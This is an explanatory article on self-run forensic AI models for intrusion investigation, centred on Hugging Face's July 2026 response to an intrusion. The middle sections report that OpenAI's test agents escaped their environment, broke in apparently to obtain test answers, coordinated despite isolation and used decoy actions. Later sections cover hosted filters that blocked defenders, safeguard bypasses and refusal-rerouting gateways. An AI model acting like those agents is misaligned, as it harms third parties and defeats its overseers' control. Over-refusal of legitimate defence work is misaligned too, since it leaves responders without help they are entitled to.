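# Sovereign forensic AI: access control, tool-use logging and human responsibility for containment

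## What a sovereign forensic AI deployment is

A sovereign forensic AI deployment is an AI model that an organisation or a state runs on infrastructure it controls, under rules it sets, to investigate computer intrusions. Investigators give the model system logs, malicious programs and records of an attacker's commands, and use its output to work out what happened. The main alternative is a hosted model, which runs on a provider's machines and which customers use over the internet, subject to the provider's rules and filters.

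The idea drew wide attention in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an intrusion into its servers. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its responders first tried commercial models, which blocked their requests, so they did the analysis with a downloadable model on the company's own machines. OpenAI later disclosed that models it was evaluating had carried out the intrusion.

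### The stages of an incident response

Most of what happens on a computer network is harmless. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an "event" as any observable occurrence, such as a login attempt. It defines an "incident" as an event that actually or imminently endangers information or a system, or that breaks the law or security policy. Incident response involves detection, evidence collection, analysis, containment and recovery. These stages overlap in practice, and a team may disconnect one machine while still copying data from another.

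Detection starts with alerts. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are usually thousands a day, of which analysts can examine only a small part. A language model can review the alerts first and rank them. Hugging Face was running such a system before the intrusion, and the system flagged the compromise.

NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) still describes the basic routine for collecting evidence. The analyst plans which sources to copy, weighing each one's likely value, the effort required, and how soon the data will be lost (the contents of a computer's memory disappear when it is switched off). After copying, the analyst computes a digest of the original and of the copy. A digest is a short string that changes if the data changes, so matching digests show that the copy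 is faithful. If the case may go to court or a disciplinary hearing, the team also keeps a chain of custody, which records who held the evidence and what they did to it. A language model adds little at this stage, because copying and computing digests must give the same result every time, and ordinary forensic tools already do that.

A model is most useful for analysis. Investigators want to know how the intruder got in and which machines and accounts the intruder used, in what order, and one file rarely contains the whole answer. An intrusion detection log may link an event to a machine, the machine's audit log may link it to a user account, and a third log may show what that account did. Language models can read text in many formats and combine scattered facts into a timeline. They can also extract indicators of compromise, traces such as addresses or file hashes that point to an intrusion,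 and explain what malware does when its author has disguised the code.

But a single incident may produce millions of log entries, far more than a model can take in at once, and nearly all of them record routine activity. Cadet and colleagues therefore filter the logs first, using a library of fixed queries. Each query looks for one kind of suspicious activity and condenses the matching events, sometimes thousands of them, into a ranked summary. The software then indexes these summaries by meaning and selects those closest to the investigator's question, for example which host is infected. The model receives only the selected summaries, with an instruction to answer from the evidence or indicate that the evidence is insufficient.

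The researchers tested eight model configurations. Over 17 malware cases, average recall (the share of items in the reference answers that a model found) was 94% for the hosted Claude Sonnet 4, 89% for DeepSeek V3 and 81% for Llama 3.1 70B, which ran locally. A smaller local model that Cisco had built for security work reached only 71%, so specialised training did not make up for weaker reasoning. Without the filtering and retrieval, the system missed all of the attackers' infrastructure.

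In a second test, the attacker had worked through a Windows network's directory of accounts. One trace of the attack was a mismatch between the name on a login certificate request and the name on the certificate. Each log entry looked legitimate on its own. The best result on this test was 96% recall of the attacker's steps, with no false steps reported.

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the gap between hosted and local ones may well have changed since. The dependence on queries will probably remain a limit for longer. The researchers developed their query library for the same kinds of attack they tested. An unfamiliar attack needs new queries, and without them the log lines that reveal it may never reach the model.

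Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing the expansion of an incident, for instance by moving an infected machine to an isolated network. Next comes eradication, in which the team deletes malware and disables the accounts the intruder had taken over, and then recovery, in which it restores systems from clean backups, installs patches and changes passwords. A model can draft options for each of these steps, but the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) found that earlier work had favoured detecting threats over repairing the damage, and that human experts still do much of the work of finding concrete remedies. Errors can also do more harm here than in analysis, since a mistaken shutdown can stop a business for hours, while a mistaken timeline wastes some of an analyst's time. Nelson and colleagues accept automatic containment for some actions,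 such as quarantining malware, but recommend that human handlers always be able to select and perform containment actions themselves.

### What the evidence contains

An exploit is code, or a method, that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The payload is the part of an attack that does the harm once the exploit has succeeded. It may encrypt files for ransom, or install a program that lets the intruder return. The intruder then needs a way to communicate with the machines under their control, which is called command and control, or C2. MITRE, a US research organisation that keeps a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, notes that attackers commonly make this traffic resemble normal traffic, so a C2 message may look like an ordinary web request.

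Such material is sensitive for the victim because it can include working passwords and access keys, as well as details of unrepaired flaws. A copied disk can also hold information unrelated to the intrusion, and NIST gives medical and financial records as examples. Anyone who sends the evidence to an outside service also sends this information.

A defender who wants to know what a malicious script does and an attacker who wants to improve it both have to submit the script to an AI model. Their requests differ in context, which EY's article *When AI breaks containment, can we still control the response?* describes as who is asking, with what authority, in which environment and under what oversight. Little of that context is visible in the text of a request, so filters that rely on the text will block some legitimate investigations. Hugging Face ran into this guardrail lockout.

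### Model, agent and system

People use "the AI" for at least three different things, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

The model is a very large set of numbers used to turn input text into output text. By itself, it cannot open a file, search a log or disconnect a server. An agent is a model together with a harness, the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools. A tool call is a request in the model's output to run a query or program. The harness carries out the request or blocks it. EY counts the tools, permissions, data, infrastructure and people accountable for decisions as parts of the whole system, which is larger than the agent.

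Cadet and colleagues recorded failures that show why the layers matter. In some cases, no query covered the relevant evidence. In others, the retrieval step left the evidence out or size limits cut it off. In others, the model had the evidence but reasoned badly, and a better model would help only with this last kind of failure.

Similarly, an agent can isolate a machine only if its harness offers a tool for that and the credential behind the tool has the necessary rights. The same model can be limited to reading copies of logs at one organisation and able to shut down the payroll server at another.

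### Open weights and hosting

A model is made up of numbers called weights, or parameters, which store what it learned in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download and run. Open source is a stricter term. PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?* explains that the Open Source Initiative's definition of a fully open-source model also includes the training data. Few investigators will ever need that data, but they do need a file that runs on their own machines and a licence that permits the use.

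Many models are available for such a deployment. More than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025 had open weights, according to the OECD's *AI openness*, which also mentions companies and governments that use them in fields such as health care and national security, where they consider the data too sensitive to share. Once a developer releases the weights, it cannot recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, treats this as a risk because users can remove the built-in safeguards through further training. Irreversible release also helps defenders, because nobody can withdraw or alter the copy on their disk in the middle of an investigation, but they have to supply whatever safeguards the use requires.

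Downloading a model is much easier than running it. The trade publication Forkast reported that GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used, has 744 billion parameters and a permissive licence. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 744 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary office computer can handle. Many organisations would have to rent the hardware or accept weaker results from a smaller model.

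Open weights alone do not make a deployment sovereign, because a provider can also host an open-weight model and put its own filters in front of it. An organisation with a sovereign deployment can still use hosted models. Mari DeGrazia teaches a course on local models in forensics at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia names privacy, the cost of processing large volumes of data and freedom from providers' restrictions as reasons to run a model locally. But DeGrazia advises against using only local models, because commercial ones are usually the best available.

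### Two kinds of sovereignty

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, distinguishes data sovereignty (where data is stored and how its holders treat it) from operational sovereignty (who has the final say over what the AI may do). The second term has no settled meaning. IBM uses it for control over how computing environments operate, while Cisco's *What is sovereign AI?* connects it with a system that keeps working after a foreign provider ends its support or a government imposes sanctions.

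The Talos distinction is the most useful for forensic work, because an organisation can have one kind of sovereignty without the other. For example, a bank might keep all its logs in a national data centre and analyse them there with a provider's model. Its data never leaves the country, but the provider's filters still determine whether the bank gets an explanation of an exploit, and an update by the provider can change the answer from one week to the next. A bank that runs a model of its own choice on rented machines abroad sets the rules itself, but its evidence is held in another jurisdiction. Operational sovereignty still includes safeguards, but Cisco Talos argues that the organisation should control them itself.

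The purpose of sovereignty also depends on who wants it. A company mostly wants to continue its investigation when a hosted model refuses a request or goes offline, and to keep its credentials inside the company. A state has those concerns and others, including sanctions, dependence on a few foreign suppliers, and public services that have come to rely on AI. A deployment that satisfies a company may fall short for a state if its chips, software updates or specialists come from abroad. Cisco Talos also suggests an option between the two, in which firms in one sector jointly pay for and govern a shared model, but calls it the most speculative of its options. Hugging Face's July 2026 deployment was a company deployment.

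### Containment and confinement

In incident response, containment means stopping an intruder from spreading, for example by isolating a machine or revoking a credential. Writers on AI safety often use the same word for keeping an AI system within its limits, as the title of the EY article does. When an AI system helps to fight intrusions, "containment failed" could mean either that the intruder spread or that the defender's own AI system exceeded its limits. It is clearer to use "confinement" for the technical limits on what the AI system can reach or change, and "containment" only for action against an intruder.

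### From a log line to a decision

Suppose monitoring software at a hospital flags one line in a network log. At 02:14 a billing server opened a connection to an address that no machine in the hospital had contacted before. The analyst on the night shift finds that the server has repeated the connection every sixty seconds since. She copies the server's memory first, because a restart would wipe it, and then its disk and the surrounding logs. She computes a digest of each item and enters the item in the custody record.

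Next she asks the hospital's own model what happened on the server before the first connection. The harness runs the permitted searches on the copies, and the model produces a short timeline that cites a log line for each entry: a login from a maintenance contractor's account at 01:50, a new scheduled task at 02:09, and the first connection at 02:14. The model suggests command-and-control traffic as the most likely explanation. The analyst opens the three log lines, and they match the timeline. Software updaters also make regular connections, so she calls the contractor, who had nobody working that night.

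The agent has a tool that could isolate the server, but the tool has an approval gate, which stops the system until an authorised person consents. The server also handles admissions, so isolating it would leave the morning staff working on paper. The analyst takes the timeline to the incident lead, who weighs this disruption against the chance that the intruder will reach the patient records. The lead approves the isolation and tells the analyst to leave the server switched on.

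## The Hugging Face investigation of July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face learned this only on 20 July, a week after it had stopped the intrusion. Until then, its responders had to work out from logs what an unknown intruder had done. Hugging Face described that work in its disclosure of 16 July and in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a much longer technical timeline it published on 27 July.

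### The alarm

According to Hugging Face, its triage system flagged the compromise by connecting several signals in the company's security telemetry, the stream of records from servers and security tools. In its disclosure, Hugging Face does not identify the model the triage system used. The triage was separate from the later analysis with GLM-5.2.

The alarm did not bring people in as quickly as it should have. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a detailed summary of the timeline, reports that the system assigned the alert the wrong severity and did not notify the on-call staff, which delayed the team. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a second summary, places the fault earlier, reporting that the signals were never combined during the attack. Both summaries report that the alert was not given the priority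 it needed, but neither states how long the delay was.

The timing made this worse, because almost two thirds of the attacker actions that responders recovered took place over the weekend. From the timeline, noze counted 3,779 recovered actions on Thursday 9 July, 1,135 on Friday, 7,677 on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

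The responders found the component the intruder had entered through, shut it down and cut the intruder's access to the internal network. The last recovered action took place at 14:14 UTC on the Monday.

Some of the press credited the model with containing the intrusion, including the *South China Morning Post* in the headline of Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) (Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, is the developer of GLM-5.2). Hugging Face's own account gives the model only a forensic role, and EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) likewise places its work after the security team had contained the intrusion. The order of events supports this account, because much of the analysis rests on logs that the responders retrieved from the intruder's staging server while they were stopping the attack, and GLM-5.2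 could hardly have read those logs earlier.

### The refusals

The commercial models blocked requests that contained large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads and traces of command-and-control traffic. The disclosure did not name the models, but the timeline identified them. ZenML, noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, all report that they were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The list may be incomplete, since both models come from one company and Hugging Face wrote of "providers" in the plural.

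Hugging Face has not published how many requests its staff made, how they worded them or how many failed, so it is unclear whether the hosted models rejected requests from every part of the investigation or only those containing working attack code. If they rejected only the requests with attack code, a team in the same position could still use a hosted model for routine work, such as putting log lines in order, provided it was willing to send its logs to an outside provider.

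Cisco Talos says that switching to a local model delayed the response. Hugging Face does not mention any such delay in its disclosure. Trying the hosted models and then setting up a local one must have taken some time, but the company has not said how long. The lost time it does acknowledge came from the alert that failed to page anyone. Any delay from the switch probably affected the reconstruction more than the containment, because the responders could cut off the intruder's access without a complete timeline.

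### The work on GLM-5.2

The responders used a version of GLM-5.2 that the chip maker Nvidia had quantised, meaning that its weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. At four bits per weight, they take up roughly half of the 744 gigabytes mentioned earlier. NVIDIA (2026) released this version on 25 June, two weeks before the first recorded action of the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai had released the original model in mid-June and cited a comparison that put it level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The comparison covered general ability, and its result may not carry over to forensic work.

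Running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face was better placed than most victims of an intrusion to do this at short notice, because it distributes open-weight models and has the hardware and staff to run large ones. Even so, the company wrote that it had not anticipated the problem with hosted models, and it now advises others to vet a local model and have it ready before an incident.

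The intruder directed the campaign from a hijacked server outside Hugging Face. Responders recovered some of that server's logs and matched them with records from Hugging Face's own platform. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reprinted the resulting count of about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters of related actions, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Because the responders had only some of the logs, the true number of actions is probably higher.

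The dates cover the whole campaign, including preparation elsewhere. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruder entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and that the company later corrected its wording about the duration.

Hugging Face used analysis agents built on the model to review the whole action log. They assembled the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise and listed the credentials the intruder had touched. They also separated real effects from decoy activity that looked significant but had done nothing.

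The agents' output was most useful where the intruder had hidden what it was taking. The intruder had cut the stolen material into pieces, then compressed and encrypted them. An ordinary text search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets (passwords, keys and access tokens). GLM-5.2 helped the responders work out the encoding and find the encryption key, which had leaked into the logs. They could then read roughly four times as many secrets.

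The decryption is the best evidence in the case that the model was useful, partly because the result is easy to check. A wrong key produces gibberish, and a decrypted password can be compared with the real one. A timeline has no such test, so an analyst has to trace each entry back to the log and may still miss a plausible mistake about the order or purpose of two actions. Hugging Face reports that it deciphered most, but not all, of the intruder's payloads.

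GLM-5.2 also helped to build an interface where the investigators could browse the actions and compare them with the decoded payloads. This was a modest but sensible use of a language model, because it made the evidence easier for people to inspect themselves.

### Hours instead of days

Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The estimate is based on the responders' experience of earlier work, since nobody repeated the investigation without the model. It is believable for a log of this size. According to noze, reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand was not practical, and the alternative would probably have been to examine a sample.

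But the estimate can only refer to part of the investigation. On 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. The full timeline took another eleven days. The model evidently shortened the first review of the log, but it is harder to tell how much sooner it led to a final account of the intrusion, since that also depended on outside forensic specialists and, from 20 July, on information from OpenAI.

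Hugging Face expects investigations will increasingly need this kind of help. In a passage Willison (2026) quotes, the company argues that AI agents let an attacker test many more paths and replace failed ones faster, and also increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret."

### Decoys and clean rebuilds

Most of the recovered actions achieved nothing. Adrien Carreira, one of the timeline's authors, told Fortune that the agent had made every destructive call to the cloud provider's interface in "dry run" mode, which simulates a command without carrying it out. An analyst or model that read these commands in the log without their settings would report damage that never occurred. Decoys also make the log harder to interpret. Hugging Face reports that its own agents distinguished decoys from real effects, but does not report how often they were wrong.

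Because of this uncertainty, some defenders prefer not to rely on the reconstruction when repairing their systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a post-mortem of the incident, and Hugging Face's team reviewed it. A co-author of the post-mortem, writing for SANS, argues that rebuilding machines from known-good images (copies of a system saved before an attack) is better than reconstructing an attack path that a model may have hallucinated.

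Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and, as a further precaution, its compromised core server clusters from scratch. It also replaced credentials for clusters that the intruder had not directly accessed. These steps are expensive, but they protect the company even if the timeline has gaps. If it had replaced only the credentials on the model's list, any compromised credentials missing from that list would have remained usable.

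Hugging Face still needed the timeline to establish what it could not learn from a rebuild, above all what the intruder had read. It concluded that the only customer content involved was five datasets that appeared connected with the tests OpenAI was running. It also found that the intruder had read operational records of search queries.

### Comparison with OpenAI's records

Unusually, Hugging Face's findings could be checked against records from OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI's security staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server, but had not yet known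 that they were linked to OpenAI.

The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on some details. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches in its source code, although the intruder had gained permission to make them and had opened a pull request (a proposed code change). OpenAI reports that its agents modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, and that the branch was later deleted without being merged. Both accounts may be right if the review looked only at what remained in the repositories, but someone who read only noze's summary would underestimate what the agents did.

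The accounts differ more over who the attacker was. Hugging Face's timeline describes a single agent. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety laboratory Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they found roughly 700 agents, which had communicated with one another even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Hugging Face had noticed early on that the actions came from a swarm of short-lived environments. But a victim's logs record only the activity that reaches its systems, so a better model probably could not have recovered the agents' coordination from them.

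Nobody has published a comparison of GLM-5.2's individual conclusions with the evidence. At the end of July, noze still listed outside forensic confirmation as missing. OpenAI has since had advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate its key findings, which supports the general account but is not an independent test of the model's work.

### What Hugging Face has not published

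The missing error rate is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to copy the method. Hugging Face has not reported how many timeline entries its staff corrected, how many indicators turned out to be false or how many decoys the agents first mistook for real. Outsiders cannot easily work these figures out, because the company removed live credentials, internal server names and some indicators from the timeline. It had good reason to remove them, but without these details others cannot repeat the analysis, only follow it.

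Hugging Face has not published the deployment's access rules or logs either. It is therefore unclear who could use the model, which tools the analysis agents had, whether they worked on copies of the evidence, and whether anyone recorded their instructions and tool calls. The responders may have handled all of this well. The case is good evidence that a local model can do useful forensic work under pressure, but it offers little guidance on how to control one.

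### The replies

Hugging Face wrote that its experience with the refusals was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers concerned. It complained that no usage policy bound the attacker, while the filters stopped the defender. The company was right about this imbalance, although it did not yet know that OpenAI had reduced its models' tendency to refuse such work for the test.

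Four days after the disclosure, two Hugging Face staff members published *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to running an open model for cyber defence. The advice follows from what had happened, though it also suits Hugging Face, whose business is built around open models.

OpenAI (2026) responded by adding Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of OpenAI's models for security work, and encouraged other defenders to apply. This gives Hugging Face another option in a future incident, but it would not have removed the obstacle the responders are known to have met in July, because the two models named in the timeline belong to Anthropic.

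## Vetted hosted access or a model of one's own

Defenders can get around guardrail lockout mainly by getting vetted access to a hosted model, which OpenAI offered Hugging Face, or by using a model of their own. In a vetted access programme, the provider checks who the defender is and then relaxes its filters. An organisation with its own model doesn't need the provider's permission, but it has to run the model and supply the safeguards itself.

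### Why filters block responders

Providers screen requests to their strongest models with classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to detect dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 block clearly harmful requests, such as asking for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as asking the model to find vulnerabilities. They also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting more false alarms so that fewer attacks would get through.

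A responder's questions often fall within the blocked range. An attacker could send the same question about the same script, and even a much better classifier could not tell two identical texts apart. Either person could also claim to work for the victim. Distinguishing them requires facts outside the text, such as who holds the account and whether the server's owner has authorised the work.

Identity checks supply some of these facts. A provider can ask for a company's registration number or a person's photo ID, and a description of the work, then apply looser filters to that account. But the check fails if someone other than the account holder steals the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse of AI models has involved stolen customer credentials. The programmes therefore also require secure logins and monitor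 approved users.

OpenAI distinguishes blocks by its safety systems from refusals by the model itself, which has learned in training to decline some requests. Approval mainly removes the blocks, so the model may still refuse.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three levels. Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis, so it is the level most responders need. Both organisations and individuals on a paid plan can apply for it. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised attack exercises. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government review each application together. Individuals cannot apply for the two higher levels.

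Members get looser filters on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Fable is not included, but Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At every level, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. It also warns members that its filters will sometimes block permitted work.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, which it was missing because of high demand. Two days is quick for a security review, but Hugging Face's intruder was in the company's production systems for about that long, so a team that applied at the first alarm might have received its answer after the attack was over. On most business products, an administrator must then turn on access for the right people. Customers who reach Mythos through a cloud provider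 wait about five more business days.

Applicants for Defense Access must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will need phishing-resistant authentication, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. These rules make stolen accounts less useful, but an organisation that has just lost control of its own accounts may struggle to meet them, so it is much easier to apply before an incident.

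Many victims hire an outside firm to investigate. The firm needs separate approval, which takes about a week, to use the programme for clients. In a managed service, its clients may receive only finished work that its staff have reviewed.

In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page also listed reasons for turning an organisation down, including the legal environment it operates in and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Vetted access may therefore be hardest to get for some of the organisations with the most reason to want a sovereign deployment.

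### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak, with two levels. It recommends Daybreak Blue for most security teams, including those doing incident response and malware analysis. Adults, companies and governments can apply, though not in every region. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that do advanced security testing and includes models trained specifically for cyber work.

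At the end of November, Blue relaxed the filters on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red relaxed them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A responder with Blue alone has to choose between OpenAI's newest models and fewer refusals.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the access levels by the share of advanced cyber requests completed in an internal test. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard filters and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. The requests were for outputs such as exploit chains and ways around a login, so the test gives little evidence of how often a model refuses to explain a log or a piece of malware. It does show that lifting the filters makes almost no difference where the model itself has learned to refuse.

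OpenAI gives no target for approval times. Even after approval, the standard filters stay on until an administrator enables Daybreak, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user must also turn on a switch that is off by default. A responder under pressure could easily mistake a forgotten switch for guardrail lockout. Individual members also need a hardware security key, and a member who loses every way of signing in must wait 48 hours to recover the account, even with a saved recovery key.

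The OpenAI contract lets the company suspend a customer's access at its sole discretion and without a refund. Customers must also cover certain third-party claims if someone uses their approved credentials in breach of the terms. Governments have a separate track, which allows only defensive work for an approved government purpose.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a provider does not keep prompts or answers once it has processed a request, so a later break-in at the provider would expose much less. But the provider still receives the evidence, which means zero retention does not help an organisation that is not allowed to send credentials outside.

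Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme, unless the organisation has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days for those models, or longer if the data becomes part of a safety investigation. Forensic evidence could well trigger such an investigation, because it contains attack code and stolen passwords. The programme also requires human review of automated safety flags by default, so Anthropic's staff might read some of the evidence. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak does not change whether data is retained.

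Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic called data retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests." OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also acknowledges that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are seen together.

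Both companies have since moved towards the same compromise, in which the customer stores the data and automated systems check it for misuse. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, sends alerts to the customer and doesn't require any Anthropic employee to review the data. With OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on it. Anthropic's version was still not generally available in early December, while OpenAI already required its version for projects that combine GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention.

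### Four arrangements

Vetted access is one of four basic arrangements. An organisation can also pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model on machines reserved for that customer (single-tenant hosting). Or it can run the model itself, either on a connected network or on an air-gapped one, which has no link to outside networks.

| | Vetted hosted access | Single-tenant hosted model | Self-run, connected | Self-run, air-gapped |
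|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | Provider processes the evidence and often stores it | Hosting company processes the evidence | Evidence stays inside, but a network route out exists | Lowest; people carry data in and out |
| Refusal risk | Reduced, but still present | Only what the chosen model learned in training | Same as single-tenant | Same as single-tenant |
| Capability | Strongest models | Best open-weight models | Best model the hardware can run | Same as connected, but with no online look-ups |
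| Cost | Payment per use | Rent for reserved machines | Hardware and specialist staff | Hardware, staff and manual updates |
| Who answers for safeguards | Provider for filters and monitoring; customer for its users | Mostly the customer | The organisation | The organisation |

Vetted access is probably the cheapest option for occasional use. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists Fable 5.1 at a base price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At those rates, an investigation that used 100 million input tokens and produced five million would cost $1,250. An agent that rereads the same logs at every step uses far more input, but Anthropic has cut the price by 75% for material the model has already processed.

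A self-run model costs roughly the same whether anyone uses it or not. A team that handles two serious incidents a year would leave expensive machines idle most of the time, unless it also used them for daily work such as sorting alerts. Cisco Talos warns that buying the processors can take months and that most security teams have no staff who can run such a system.

Single-tenant hosting avoids the need to buy machines, but Cisco Talos says reserved capacity is often scarce. A customer who has to use shared machines instead may face the host's filters again, as well as the data-sharing problems it wanted to avoid. An organisation that plans to rent machines during an emergency should therefore reserve them in advance.

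An air gap protects secrets best but slows the work. Staff have to carry in every log and every model update, and the model cannot check a suspicious address against an online database. Most companies would find this excessive, though it may suit an agency whose logs are classified.

### Rerouting refused requests

Cisco Talos also describes a hybrid in which the organisation sends most requests to a hosted model through a gateway, a program that detects refusals and passes any refused request to a smaller model that the organisation controls. This costs much less than running a large model for everything, and the analyst does not have to stop and rewrite the request. Talos sees the main difficulty as getting both models to interpret a request the same way.

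The hybrid has two other weaknesses. The hosted provider receives the evidence before its model can refuse the request, so switching to the local model after a refusal does not protect confidentiality. And hosted models are most likely to refuse requests involving working exploits and malware, so the smaller local model often gets the hardest material in the case. A safer design would sort requests before sending anything and give files that contain credentials only to the local model.

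The gateway also has to detect less obvious refusals. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Fable 5, they send it to the older Opus 4.8 and notify the user. A gateway that checks only for an error message could accept the weaker model's answer as Fable's.

Cisco Talos recommends measuring how often a hosted model refuses a team's requests before deciding what to build. A team that gets few refusals in realistic work may need only a small fallback. The test should include real attack material, because everyday questions about alerts rarely trigger the filters.

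### A model shared by a sector

The shared sector model that Cisco Talos proposes would build on the groups many industries already use to exchange warnings about attacks. Members could split the cost of hardware that each would rarely use, and tune the model to the attacks their sector faces.

Talos points out that the members would have to agree on rules of use, and that in an attack on the whole sector they would all need the same machines at once. They would also put evidence of their own weaknesses on a system shared with competitors, so the operator would have to keep each member's data separate. Talos names no sector that has built such a system.

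Banks have taken the less ambitious step of negotiating terms together. Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards partly with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. This approach is much easier than running a model together and gives a sector some influence over a provider, but the provider still controls the model.

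### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Using their method, they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could do the same, but the controls remained in place while the two sides negotiated.

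The defenders whom Anthropic had vetted lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore it to "certain trusted partners." According to Anthropic, these were US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days.

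Government users also had trouble with access. On 24 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, could no longer use the model. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to customers the US government had approved.

The suspension ended eight days before the first recorded action of the Hugging Face attack. A responder in late June could still have used other hosted models, including Opus 4.8, and would have lost only the strongest ones. The suspension was a clearer warning to organisations outside the United States, because the order targeted foreign users and US organisations regained access first.

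### Control or capability

The best argument for a self-run model is continuity, because a provider's errors and safeguards can disrupt hosted access, as governments can. OpenAI has acknowledged that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove Daybreak Blue access from some individual accounts, whose owners had to reapply. The new classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return also flags more harmless requests from legitimate users during ordinary coding and debugging.

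But a self-run model can also fail during an intrusion. If it runs on the network that the intruder has entered, the intruder may be able to reach it, or the responders may have to shut down the machines it depends on. A hosted model runs elsewhere, so it would still be available, provided the responders could sign in safely. An organisation that wants to rely on its own forensic model during an intrusion should therefore keep it separate from its everyday systems.

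Hosted models are more capable, though how much more is uncertain. Cisco Talos argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, and in June Axios described Chinese open-weight models as rivals to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Mythos since then. The difference hardly matters for an easy task, such as extracting addresses from a log, but a stronger model might find a step in an attack that a weaker one misses.

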